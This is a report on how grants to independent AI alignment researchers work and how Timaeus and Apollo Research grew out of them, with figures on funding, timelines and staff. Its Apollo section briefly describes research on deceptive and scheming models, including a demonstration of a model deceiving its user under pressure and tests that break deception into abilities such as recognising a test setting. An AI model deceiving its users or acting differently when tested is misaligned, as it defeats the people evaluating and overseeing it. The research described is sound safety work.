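# Alignment organizations founded by formerly grant-funded independent researchers

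## How do individual grants for independent alignment research work?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to notice when they do not. Part of it is mathematics, and much of the rest is experiments on trained models, such as tracing which internal components produce a behaviour or checking whether a model will deceive its users.

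AI companies, universities and non-profit institutes employ people to do alignment research. Independent researchers do it without an employer and usually live on an individual grant, which a funder gives to a named person for living costs or a short project. Some work this way because jobs are hard to get. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *April 2023*, a report on the grants of the donor-funded Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), that junior researchers had very few other ways into the field when MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, started. University money can also tie a researcher to a topic or to teaching duties. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, treats such ties as a reason to offer a student a grant under its *Career development and transition funding* programme.

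Other people want to pursue an idea that no employer has taken up, or that even their funder doubts. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF evaluator, strongly disagreed with the direction of Alexander Turner's alignment research. He still counted the grants to Turner among the fund's best of recent years, partly because Turner's results had shown him he was wrong on some points.

### One grant, step by step

Joseph Bloom's case illustrates most of the stages. Bloom applied to the LTFF for money to keep studying decision transformers, models that choose actions in a game-like environment by treating play as a sequence to continue. He already had a first result, an account of some of the circuits (groups of internal components that together carry out a computation) in a model trained on a simple environment.

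Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, read the write-up and heard from a reference that Bloom had been among the top three participants in ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers. Larsen also asked what Bloom would do without the grant. The likely alternatives were another funder or an engineering job at a safety organization. Larsen, who thought people generally get more done inside an organization than alone, urged Bloom to apply for the jobs. But competition for them was stiff, and Larsen thought Bloom would probably not get one. The fund gave Bloom $50,000.

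LTFF evaluators voted on proposals by scoring them, and the fund paid for proposals whose average score passed a threshold. A commenter who had served on the fund described this process under the 2023 launch announcement of a grants programme at Manifund, an online platform for charitable funding. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for a response. The fund approved 37% of all applications and half of those it did not reject at first sight.

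Habryka's starting point for stipends was the industry salary minus 30%, which was meant to be high enough to keep good people from leaving for companies and low enough to deter those looking for easy income with little supervision. Habryka also thought that self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees, since they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. For a job worth $200,000 a year, the two rules together give between $168,000 and $196,000. Many grants were far smaller. In June 2022 the LTFF awarded one researcher $15,000 for six months of alignment work and another researcher $70,000 for six months spent surveying the field and beginning to contribute.

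When the money runs out, the grantee reports on what it paid for. Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, sent Manifund a final report on a $7,200 grant that paid for five weeks of research he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. For a researcher who wants a second grant, published work probably matters more than a report. Turner received about $30,000 from the LTFF in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022, and was then approved for a full year's stipend of $220,000. Habryka argued for continuing to fund him based on the quality of the work he had already produced.

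In July 2023, two Manifund grantmakers gave Bloom another $25,000, which Manifund credits with six more months of research. He used it to release SAE Lens, a software library for studying the insides of language models, and to work with Google DeepMind on a related project. He then took a job, and he now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Other grantees stop their research when their funding runs out, and a few found organizations.

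### Who decides, and how fast

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest, covers thirteen funders. Besides the LTFF, three of them matter most to the history of groups that began with one researcher on a stipend, and each decides on grants differently.

Manifund mainly uses regranting, in which a donor gives money to the platform and divides it among regrantors, individual experts who each control a budget. A regrantor finds a promising person, often through a conversation, and writes a public explanation of the grant. Manifund's staff then check only that the grant is legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission. Manifund argues that this encourages speculative grants that a committee would water down, and that a regrantor with a handful of grantees has time to give advice and make introductions, unlike a grant officer with hundreds. The drawback is that grants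 depend on who knows whom. Other kinds of grants have the same problem. A commenter on the LTFF's closing notice observed that in a field this small, many grantees will be friends or former colleagues of their funders.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded mainly by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, awards grants in two stages. First, about 40 "Speculators", each with a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000, can approve quick Speculation Grants. Applicants who receive one are guaranteed a place in the full round, where a panel of part-time recommenders (twelve in 2026) assesses how much good more money would do at each organization.

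A procedure called the S-Process turns those judgements into grants. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a similar procedure used on a new platform of the same name. Each evaluator lists projects in the order they would give them money, and each funder makes a similar list of the evaluators they trust. If one funder would support a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone.

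Coefficient Giving relies on its own staff. Applicants for its individual career grants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a short budget, a CV and, if they have one, an academic transcript. The grants fund retraining more than research, and cover graduate study, unpaid internships and months of self-directed learning. Grantees must tell the funder about other income, which can reduce the award. Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* puts the programme's total for 2022–2024 at $6.7 million. That is small compared with the funder's grants to organizations, most of which its staff seek out themselves. Grants to organizations can also be approved quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes how staff approved a $10 million grant for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

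| Programme | Size of grant | Speed | Who decides | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | $5,000–$200,000 | Median response 29 days (2022 to April 2023) | Fund managers, by average score | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*; Bergal and colleagues |
| Manifund regrants | $5,000–$50,000 for early projects (2025) | Under a week from recommendation to payment, when needed | One regrantor | Manifund |
| SFF | About $550,000 on average (2026 main round) | About a month after approval for a Speculation Grant; six to eight months for a full round | Speculators, then recommenders and funders | Manifund; Survival and Flourishing Fund |
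| Coefficient Giving, career grants | Set by the applicant's needs | Target of six weeks | Staff, sometimes with outside advisers | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety grants generally | $12,000–$160 million | Varies | Staff | Manifund |

### Who still funds individuals in late 2026

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back and closing it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead cited the arrival of other funders, more attractive uses of the managers' time, and legal considerations. Grants to individuals were among the kinds that took disproportionate effort and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money goes to existing applicants and other long-term projects, and about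 $0.9 million goes to a successor.

That successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes applications from individuals at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists $10,000–$150,000 as the usual grant size. The fund has a full-time team, whereas the LTFF relied on people who spent most of their week doing research or running organizations. At launch, EA Funds declined to promise a response time and warned that the first months would be slow.

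Manifund still makes regrants to individuals. Its *Where regrantors give* records $38,000 for one person's "general career support" in January 2026 and many smaller awards for single projects or travel, although the largest sums go to established groups. For the next round, Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* proposed budgets of $50,000 per regrantor if Manifund could raise $2 million in donations. Lightcone Commons is also open to individuals, and expected to distribute about $45 million to all kinds of recipients in its first round.

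It is less clear whether Coefficient Giving still runs its career programme. Manifund reports that the programme moved on 4 September 2026 to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants to individuals and new projects this year. But Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* still listed the programme among its open calls in mid-November. The listing may be out of date, since BlueDot had been assessing applications jointly with Coefficient since May. Either way, funding for people changing careers is still available.

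SFF is the exception among the funders still operating. It will not recommend money for an independent researcher who has no fiscal sponsor.

### From a person to an organization

A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives money and employs staff for a project without its own legal entity. This lets a researcher accept charitable funding and take on colleagues before setting up a charity. Some platforms now offer fiscal sponsorship themselves, including Lightcone Commons, which provides it to individuals whose work qualifies as charitable.

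A founder who wants a separate legal entity can register a charity or a company, and the choice affects who can fund the group and on what terms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a non-profit to have charity status or a sponsor that has it, and a company to be incorporated and have its own bank account. A company may receive an investment instead of a grant. By default, recipients must also release the resulting intellectual property openly, which matters more to a firm that hopes to sell software than to a group that publishes papers.

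A lone grantee pays for insurance and taxes out of a stipend, but an organization has to run a payroll, recruit, and find enough useful work for everyone it hires, which takes time the founder used to spend on research. Some grants help researchers start an organization. The LTFF approved $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish to cover six months of stipend and operating costs while he started Palisade Research, which studies and publicizes risks from AI. It also approved $195,000 as a year's seed money for Leap Laboratories, which set out to build tools for examining models of any design.

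A full team needs far more money. At a modest $100,000 per person per year, including overheads, eight people cost $800,000 a year, more than five times the top of the Transformative AI Fund's usual range. The group therefore has to persuade institutional funders, whose smallest grants can be larger than any the founder has handled. Grants from Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety organizations that opened in September 2026, start at $200,000.

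Renewal becomes riskier too, because a funder's rejection may threaten the salaries of a whole group on the same date, rather than one independent researcher's income. An SFF round takes six to eight months, and past support doesn't guarantee more, so a group that depends on one needs well over half a year of runway (the time it can keep going on the money it has) when it applies.

EA Funds argues that these large grants depend on earlier small ones, and that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. It was raising money for such small grants when it made this argument, and it is hard to establish whether early grants caused later growth.

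### Which groups count

The comparison includes a group only if a founder held an individual grant before founding it, the group continued the work that the grant supported or grew directly from that work, and the group directs other people's research. The last condition excludes some successful ventures, such as Manifold Markets, whose three founders shared $200,000 in LTFF stipends in 2022, because the company runs a forecasting platform. The clearest remaining cases are Timaeus, which grew out of work on a mathematical theory of how models learn, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend.

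In this comparison, a group has "scaled" if it lasted at least two years and reached a paid team of eight or more people working on directions the founders set. The threshold of eight was chosen for this comparison and is not a standard in the field; a threshold of five or fifteen could classify some groups differently. Grants to individuals could hardly sustain a team of eight. The two-year condition excludes groups that hire quickly on a single large grant and close when it is spent.

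## How did Timaeus grow out of a six-month research project?

Timaeus started as a six-month project to find out whether one research agenda was worth pursuing. Jesse Hoogland, its executive director, had entered AI safety less than a year before he proposed the project. He had studied physics in Amsterdam, finished a master's degree in 2021, and then spent a year on a health technology startup. In an early 2026 interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, Hoogland said he had realized he did not care about the startup. He was also increasingly afraid of what AI might do, having watched problems that had been open for years suddenly be solved.

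In the winter of 2022–23, Hoogland joined the third cohort of MATS. He spent six weeks online and two months in Berkeley, in a group on deceptive AI led by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, and stayed for the follow-on phase. According to MATS's profile *Jesse Hoogland*, his interest in how AI systems develop during training dates from this period. He shared an office with Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research.

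### From a theory to an agenda

One of Hoogland's future co-founders introduced him to singular learning theory (SLT). Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting the numbers that determine its behaviour (its parameters) to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. Many parameter settings can give the same loss. SLT relates the shape of the loss around a setting to how complex the learned solution is and how well it will work on new data. SLT shares much of its mathematics with statistical physics, so Hoogland thought he had an advantage here over others in AI safety.

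Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote a series of posts explaining SLT to alignment researchers. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had already sketched how the theory might help with interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. In 2023 they and others ran the SLT and Alignment Summit, where about 140 people online and 40 in person learned the theory and started working on open problems. The organizers recorded more than 30 hours of lectures and prepared about 200 pages of notes.

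The summit also produced a research agenda called developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's internal structure forms during training. Interpretability researchers often study finished models instead. The agenda began from the hypothesis that important structure forms in phase transitions, changes during training that resemble water turning to ice. If so, researchers who could detect these transitions would know when to look for new structure, and might catch dangerous capabilities or values as they formed.

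### The 2023 proposal

Hoogland posted the proposal on Manifund in the summer of 2023, through the platform's open call. It named Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden as the core team. They wanted six months to assess whether developmental interpretability was a viable research programme. They had secured no other funding but had sent similar, broader applications to SFF and to Lightspeed Grants, another programme funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn.

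The team planned to start small by finishing its analysis of phase transitions in a toy model that researchers use to study how networks pack many features into little space. They would then do the same for induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Next, they would look for transitions in other models whose internal structure researchers already partly understood, and compare what formed at each transition with what was there at the end of training. The proposal also included a fellowship for someone to assess confidentially whether the research could speed up AI capabilities.

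The six-month project was an inexpensive way to test an idea before building an organization around it, but the test was loose. The team promised papers, set no numerical threshold for success, and wrote that they expected the evidence to confirm that the agenda was viable. They would also judge whether their own research had worked.

Rachel Weinberg, one of Manifund's regrantors, offered to add 10% to whatever others gave, and Hubinger took up the offer. *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, a Manifund newsletter from that summer, records $112,000 for the project. Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd also contributed. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund's look back at its own grants, Jesse Richardson puts the four regrantors' total at $143,200. The project raised $144,650 in all. Two of the four had ties to MATS, where Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, the project's leader, and Kidd was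 co-director.

### Were the founders independent researchers on grants?

Hoogland later told Manifund that this was "the first funding we received for research". The summit had funding too, but that money supported the people running the event. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) grant table lists a $20,000 Speculation Grant, undated in the table, for "SLT Summit organizers", with the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity, as the recipient.

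None of the four core members is named in Bergal and colleagues' list of the grants that the LTFF made between January 2022 and April 2023. They could still have received an earlier stipend, because the list has many anonymous entries, 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, and the list ends about three months before the Manifund money arrived.

Hoogland best fits the description of a grant-funded independent researcher. Manifund listed the grant under his name, it paid for a short project, and no employer directed the work. But he had held the grant for less than three months when Timaeus launched, and he had applied as part of a team. Van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel fit less well, since this shared grant is the only research money that can be traced to them before the launch. Murfet does not fit, because he had a university post.

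Liam Carroll, who was not a founder, is a better example of the usual path. In February 2023 the LTFF gave Carroll $8,000 to spend six weeks writing posts explaining SLT to computer scientists. Later that year Lightspeed awarded $50,900 to a project listed as "Carroll Developmental Interpretability". Carroll worked on one of the agenda's early papers as an independent researcher before joining Timaeus.

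Timaeus therefore only narrowly meets the condition that a founder held an individual grant before founding the group. It began as a small team with a shared project, and one member had a secure academic job, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when a funder pays one person to work alone than its place among the clearest cases might suggest.

### Launch and first hires

The project was still running when *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced the organization on 22 October. Timaeus is named after the dialogue in which Plato matched the elements to geometric solids. Its staff worked remotely, and Ashgro was its fiscal sponsor.

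When Timaeus (2024) published its first progress report in early 2024, it had just finished a round of hiring and had six people: three core members, two research assistants (George Wang and Zach Furman) and a research lead. Murfet's group at Melbourne remained a close collaborator. The team reported that its early results, including estimates of the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's complexity, had made it substantially more confident in the agenda. Two of the papers behind that judgement were mostly or entirely finished before Timaeus launched.

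By then, SFF had given Timaeus much more money than Manifund had. SFF's table lists $426,000 for Timaeus, plus $29,400 through Lightspeed. Manifund (2026) attributes the combined $455,000 to SFF alone, and Richardson rounds the award up to $500,000. With the Manifund grant, the total for 2023 was about $600,000.

Still, in early 2024 Timaeus had only enough money to last until October, and it paid well below the usual rates in AI safety research. Its staff accepted the low pay because they believed in the mission, but the group expected to lose excellent researchers because of it in the long run. It also wanted more computing power and, above all, senior researchers who could choose directions and lead projects. Its first hires did not meet that need because they were research assistants, who need supervision themselves.

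### Building a community

Few alignment researchers knew SLT, and few mathematicians trained in SLT worked on alignment, so Timaeus spent part of its time teaching. In its launch announcement, Timaeus argued that AI safety lacked senior researchers and mentors, and that established scientists could fill these roles sooner than young people already in the field could grow into them. A mathematical agenda gave such scientists a problem close to what they already knew.

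The team began teaching before the organization had a name. In September 2023, it held a four-day workshop on SLT with collaborators at the University of Amsterdam. In November, it ran a seven-day conference in Oxford with academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. During a further two days for senior researchers, the team introduced long-term open problems.

Between events, people met in online seminars and on a Discord server. Timaeus published reading lists, a list of open problems and the software package devinterp, with introductory notebooks so that newcomers could try the methods. Its members gave talks at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and several universities, and mentored junior researchers through MATS and similar programmes.

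Some of this work helped with recruitment. Carroll and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts were independent when they worked with the team on a study of how language models develop, and by mid-2024 both had positions at Timaeus alongside other affiliations. The group had in effect seen them do the job before hiring them. A lone researcher with a stipend could also have collaborated with such people, but would have had no jobs to offer.

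It is harder to tell how much the outreach changed the wider field. Adam Gleave, who leads the safety research organization FAR.AI, gave Timaeus some credit for popularizing the study of how networks change throughout training, and pointed to similar work at the research group EleutherAI. He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally about once a month and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office in Berkeley. He also said that he had not examined the research in depth and was somewhat sceptical of this kind of theory.

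### The money gap of 2024

Gleave made these comments under a second proposal on Manifund. In mid-2024 Timaeus had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff and had secured $800,000 since October 2023 from Manifund, SFF, the LTFF and AISTOF, another AI safety fund. Subtracting the 2023 grants leaves about $200,000 from later awards. The money would last until 1 January 2025.

In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for $670,000 to spend over eight months. It now described the viability question as settled and wanted to apply its methods to practical problems, such as how easily further training can undo a model's safety training. More than half of the budget, $355,000, was for researchers and research assistants. Another $145,000 was for core and support staff, $85,000 for the fiscal sponsor's costs and a reserve, $55,000 for computing, and $30,000 for travel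 and retreats. The staff budget works out to roughly $157,000 a year for each full-time researcher and $121,000 for each core or support position.

The new project received $80,680, about 12% of what it had asked for. The platform had fully funded the first project a year earlier, but the new request was more than four times as large, and more than a handful of regrantors could easily cover. When Hoogland closed the project in August 2026, he said the team had not tried to complete all four main studies it had proposed, partly because of the shortfall and partly because its priorities had changed. Grants from the UK AI Security Institute, SFF and Coefficient Giving kept the organization going.

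The largest of these came from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. *Timaeus* (2025), a record published by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Coefficient Giving's grants, lists two awards in January 2025 totalling $1,557,000. They were for operating expenses, so Timaeus could spend them on salaries and overheads without tying the money to particular studies. The group had expected its money to run out that month. The decision may have come earlier, but the timing suggests that Timaeus would have had little time to find other funding if it had been turned down.

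Published accounts differ on how much Coefficient Giving provided in total. Manifund reports two grants in 2025, one of $2 million and one of $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both describe two grants totaling $1,557,000. Manifund may have counted that pair as one $1.5 million award, with the $2 million a separate, later grant, or it may have made a mistake. The $1,557,000 appears in the funder's own records, but only Manifund reports the $2 million.

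With the new money, Timaeus could hire again. In early 2025 it reported having eight people, plans for up to 12, and about $2.5 million in funding for the year (Timaeus, 2025). If the January grants were all for 2025, they made up about 60% of that funding.

| Date | Funding | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer to October 2023 | $144,650 raised on Manifund | Four | Manifund; Timaeus |
| Late 2023 | $455,400 from SFF and Lightspeed | Not stated | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
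| Early 2024 | Enough to last until October | Six | Timaeus |
| Mid-2024 | $800,000 secured since October 2023; $670,000 more sought, of which $80,680 arrived | 6.5 full-time equivalents | Timaeus |
| January 2025 | $1,557,000 in two Open Philanthropy grants | Not stated | Good Ventures; Open Philanthropy |
| Early 2025 | About $2.5 million for the year | Eight, with up to 12 planned | Timaeus |
| 2025 | $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving, probably overlapping with the January grants | Not stated | Manifund |
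| Early 2026 | Not stated | Roughly 10 to 20 | Hsu |

Timaeus's budget seems to have grown roughly ninefold on an annual basis, from about $145,000 for a six-month project to $2.5 million, while its staff doubled. The initial count of four may include Murfet, who had a university job, in which case the first grant supported fewer than four people. Some of the 2025 money was for people Timaeus had yet to hire.

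Timaeus met this comparison's team-size requirement in early 2025 and reached its second anniversary that October. In August 2025 it held ODYSSEY, a five-day conference in Berkeley on theoretical alignment, with the research groups PIBBSS and Simplex as partners. Its first hires had been assistants, but on 7 January 2026 it advertised for research engineers and research scientists. Around that time, Hsu put the staff at "something like 10 or 20", and Hoogland agreed. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new research organization whose founding team came partly from Timaeus and partly from the UK AI Security Institute.

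## How did Apollo Research grow out of a stipend for part-time research?

Marius Hobbhahn, who shared an office with Hoogland at MATS, had received two individual grants before he co-founded Apollo Research in May 2023. One paid for AI safety research alongside a doctorate and the other for a small mentoring programme, and neither was for starting an organization.

### Research alongside a doctorate

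Hobbhahn began a PhD in Tübingen in 2020 on making Bayesian machine learning, which tracks how uncertain a model is, fast enough for larger problems. Bergal and colleagues list a $30,103 grant that the LTFF awarded him in February 2022 for AI safety research. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a write-up by the same team of grantmakers, gives the same amount and describes a nine-month stipend for independent research alongside the PhD. It dates the award to 1 July 2022, which may be when the stipend started, since the decision was made in February. The stipend came to about $3,300 a month.

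The grantmakers thought Hobbhahn had a good record of publishing safety research on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post their work. They also noted that he belonged to a highly selective German scholarship foundation. They count several papers with leading researchers and the founding of Apollo among the grant's outcomes.

It is hard to tell how much the stipend contributed to either. Hobbhahn's CV lists three papers from 2022 that bear on safety or ethics: a survey on moral reflection as a target for alignment, a study of whether language models understand cause and effect, and an article on possible signs that a neural network is suffering. The survey matches a project he did under the researcher Beth Barnes at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. From June 2022 to April 2023 he also worked part-time for Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and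 at some point he held a grant from Emergent Ventures to explore how Bayesian methods could help AI safety.

None of the three papers is about catching deceptive models, which became Apollo's main subject. Hobbhahn worked on that subject at MATS, where Hubinger supervised his research on deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The stipend therefore seems to have supported Apollo's founder more than an early version of Apollo's research. Apollo more clearly meets the condition that a founder held an individual grant than Timaeus does, but its work is less closely related to the work the grant funded.

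The second grant, $50,000 in May 2022, was for a pilot programme to get promising people into AI safety faster. It became AI Safety Mentors and Mentees, which paired newcomers with people who worked in the field or soon would, usually for a call of 30–60 minutes every one to four weeks. After five months, according to *Announcing AI safety Mentors and Mentees*, the pilot had five mentors and 10–15 mentees. The three mentees who had made the most progress, all of whom the programme had paid, guessed that it had raised their chances of going deeper into AI safety by 15, 20 and 30 percentage points. The payments led some mentees to promise more hours than they could spare, so the programme became unpaid by default.

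The pilot was small, but it gave Hobbhahn some practice organizing other people's time and money, which a research stipend alone would not have done.

### The launch

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, 2023) introduced a London organization with a starting team of eight "researchers and engineers", although one of them, Chris Akin, was the chief operating officer. The others were Hobbhahn as director, Lee Sharkey as research and strategy lead, the engineer Dan Braun, and the researchers Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni, Jérémy Scheurer and Beren Millidge. The initial working team was closer to six, because Millidge soon left for another opportunity and Scheurer was not due to start for a few months.

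Like Hobbhahn, other Apollo staff had received small grants from the LTFF. Bushnaq had shared $125,000 with two other researchers in 2022 to study why neural networks develop separate modules. In January 2023 the fund approved another $72,560 for him and a colleague to continue for six months. Scheurer had shared $4,300 to attend a training programme in interpretability. Rusheb Shah, who joined Apollo later, received $50,000 in March 2023 for six months of learning and collaboration.

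The team planned to work on interpretability, including methods for separating features that a network stores on top of one another, and on behavioural testing. For the tests, the researchers would break deception down into simpler abilities, such as recognising that one is an AI system in a test or reasoning about how to reach a goal, and design experiments to measure each ability as well as deception as a whole.

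Hobbhahn expected that sufficiently capable models would eventually fool every behavioural test, so testers would have to examine the models' internals. But interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the most advanced models. By pursuing both behavioural testing and interpretability, Apollo could start testing immediately while it worked on better interpretability tools.

Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was Apollo's fiscal sponsor. Apollo intended to leave after 6–12 months but stayed until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose.

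### Was there a slow climb?

Hobbhahn had a university, a part-time employer and a mentor while he held the stipend. Apollo launched about 15 months after the LTFF's decision, and it listed as many people on its first day as Timaeus had in early 2025. His path had little in common with that of a researcher who works alone for years and gradually adds colleagues.

In June 2023, the month after Apollo launched, Open Philanthropy awarded it $1,535,480 for startup costs (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023). Apollo's backers funded a full team before its members had published any results together. The grant was about 51 times Hobbhahn's stipend and more than ten times Timaeus's starting funding.

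Hobbhahn said Apollo started with what he called an unusually large team because many of its members had worked together before and all of them agreed on a fairly concrete agenda. He still wanted to consolidate for a few months before hiring more people. Apollo is therefore weak evidence that a stipend can grow into an organization by itself. It fits better with the account that small grants keep people in the field long enough to find each other, and a large grant then lets them form a group. The LTFF's records are consistent with that account but cannot show that Hobbhahn, Bushnaq or the others would have left the field without the grants.

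Apollo criticized reliance on such grants in its answers to potential donors on Manifund's *Apollo Research* page. It wrote that talented people were moving from one independent grant to the next without stability or the ability to plan. It thought this discouraged people with families, who often had more experience. Apollo was raising money to hire these people, so it had a reason to stress the drawbacks. Hobbhahn still made small grants himself, later receiving a $100,000 budget on Manifund and using it for grants of $2,000–10,000. On his Manifund profile, he invites applications for small independent projects and warns that he expects to spend less than five minutes on each grant.

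### Money and staff

At launch, Apollo had enough money to start but estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. It could use another $4–6 million, which Hobbhahn raised to $7–10 million a few days later after changing the hiring plan. The Open Philanthropy award was slightly larger than the $1.4 million gap but probably did not close it. Apollo told donors on Manifund that, even with the award, it could pay its current team for about a year but could not afford the new people it wanted. The award may have been the starter funding mentioned in the launch post, with the paperwork finished a month later.

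Apollo had also received about $500,000 in SFF Speculation Grants and less than $200,000 from other funders. On Manifund, it asked for money for three positions that nobody else had covered. In the summer of 2023, three regrantors, including Hobbhahn's former mentor Hubinger, agreed on a grant of about $310,000, Manifund's largest up to that point. Smaller donations followed, and Manifund recorded $339,409 in total payments.

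Some people feared that Apollo would grow too fast. Apollo replied that it had plenty of ideas and was limited by the number of experiments it could run. Several members had supervised others before. Apollo also thought growing too slowly was the worse mistake, because it could postpone a hiring round at any time, while a new round took about three months from the job advertisement to a new hire's first weeks at work.

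Apollo budgeted about $200,000 a year per person, more than an independent researcher would usually ask for, partly because it included computing, pensions, insurance, visas and an office. At that rate, the Manifund money would pay for one person for about 20 months. Apollo estimated that its salaries were still only a tenth to a half of those at the leading AI companies.

In mid-2023 Apollo predicted that it would have 15–30 people by the following June if it found the funding. It reached the low end of that range, reporting on its first anniversary that it had grown from seven full-time staff to 15 in about eight months (Apollo Research, 2024). New employees were usually ready to contribute to the main projects within two weeks.

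Fundraising took much more of the leaders' time than they had expected, and it led Apollo to lose some people it wanted to hire or keep. They went to industry because Apollo could not make firm offers quickly enough or pay what they expected. Apollo also made the mistake of keeping its interpretability research private for the first six months. It worried that publishing might speed up AI capabilities, but later found that the lack of outside feedback was a bigger drawback than it had anticipated.

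By the end of 2024, Apollo Research was in a more comfortable position. Its *18-month update* (2024) reports five more full-time hires in six months, all of them the group's first choices, and an average runway of nine months, above its six-month minimum. The hires would have brought the group to about 20 people if nobody had left. Apollo was still looking for a funder who would commit a seven-figure sum every year, and its leaders still spent a lot of time fundraising. Sometime between mid-2023 and 2025, it also received its largest published grant, $2,178,700 that was not tied to any one project (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — General Support*).

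In January 2026 the new company announced its first round of investment, led by the venture capital firm 50Y, to fund a separate product team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. Apollo Research (2026) expected demand for its research and testing to keep growing and thought that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. Some of the research and governance work would still rely partly on philanthropy. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a new three-person office in San Francisco, which the company wanted to expand to at least ten people by the end of the year, and plans for another office in Washington.

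| Date | Funding | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | $30,103 LTFF stipend | Hobbhahn, alongside a PhD | Bergal and colleagues |
| May 2022 | $50,000 from the LTFF for the mentoring pilot | Hobbhahn and, later, five mentors | Bergal and colleagues; *Announcing AI safety Mentors and Mentees* |
| May 2023 | Starter funding, with a first-year gap of $1.4 million | Eight named, of whom one soon left and one had yet to start | Hobbhahn |
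| June 2023 | $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| Mid-2023 | About $500,000 from SFF and under $200,000 from others | Not stated | Manifund |
| From mid-2023 | $339,409 through Manifund, most of it in the first summer | Three positions sought | Manifund; Manifund |
| Between mid-2023 and 2025 | $2,178,700 from Open Philanthropy | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
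| May 2024 | Seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts to date | 15 full-time equivalents | Apollo Research |
| December 2024 | Nine months of runway on average | Five more hired in six months | Apollo Research |
| January 2026 | Seed investment led by 50Y | Not stated | Apollo Research |
| May 2026 | Not stated | Three in San Francisco, besides the London staff | Apollo Research |

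Apollo passed this comparison's threshold of eight paid staff within its first year and reached its second anniversary in May 2025.

### Testing models for governments and companies

In its launch post, Apollo Research said it would use its research to become an outside auditor of the most advanced models. At least one other group, ARC Evals, was already testing models for a wide range of dangerous abilities. Apollo planned to cover a narrower range and study deception more deeply.

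Apollo soon benefited from government interest in AI safety. In November 2023, a little over five months after Apollo's launch, the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Apollo demonstrated a language model deceiving its user under pressure there. Hobbhahn, then 27, was running the group from a shared office in Whitechapel, where a Prospect reporter met him shortly before he went to the summit to argue for regulation. During Apollo's first year, the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, hired the group to help build tests for deceptive abilities. Apollo had not created this demand, and it might have grown more slowly if it had launched a year earlier or later.

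AI companies also wanted outside testing. In Apollo's first year, OpenAI had it look for weaknesses in a service for customers to further train a model, before the service launched. Apollo also advised an AI company on the deceptive alignment part of its safety policy. It then began testing new models before their release. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI jointly developed tests for scheming, as OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes.

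Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 system cards (the safety reports that companies publish with new models) for which Apollo examined a model between August 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI published 12 of them, Anthropic three and Meta one. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its *About Apollo* page mentions evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025, but the system cards listed for that year come only from OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo may have done evaluations for other labs privately.

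A lone researcher could have invented some of these tests, but would have struggled to run them on the companies' schedules. The last five OpenAI system cards on the list came out four to eleven weeks apart, and Apollo ran 26 evaluations for GPT-5 alone. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a system card for a model Apollo had examined. Companies that share unreleased models also need a tester who can sign contracts, keep the models secure and be available again for the next release. Apollo published its security procedures in July 2023, less than two months after it launched.

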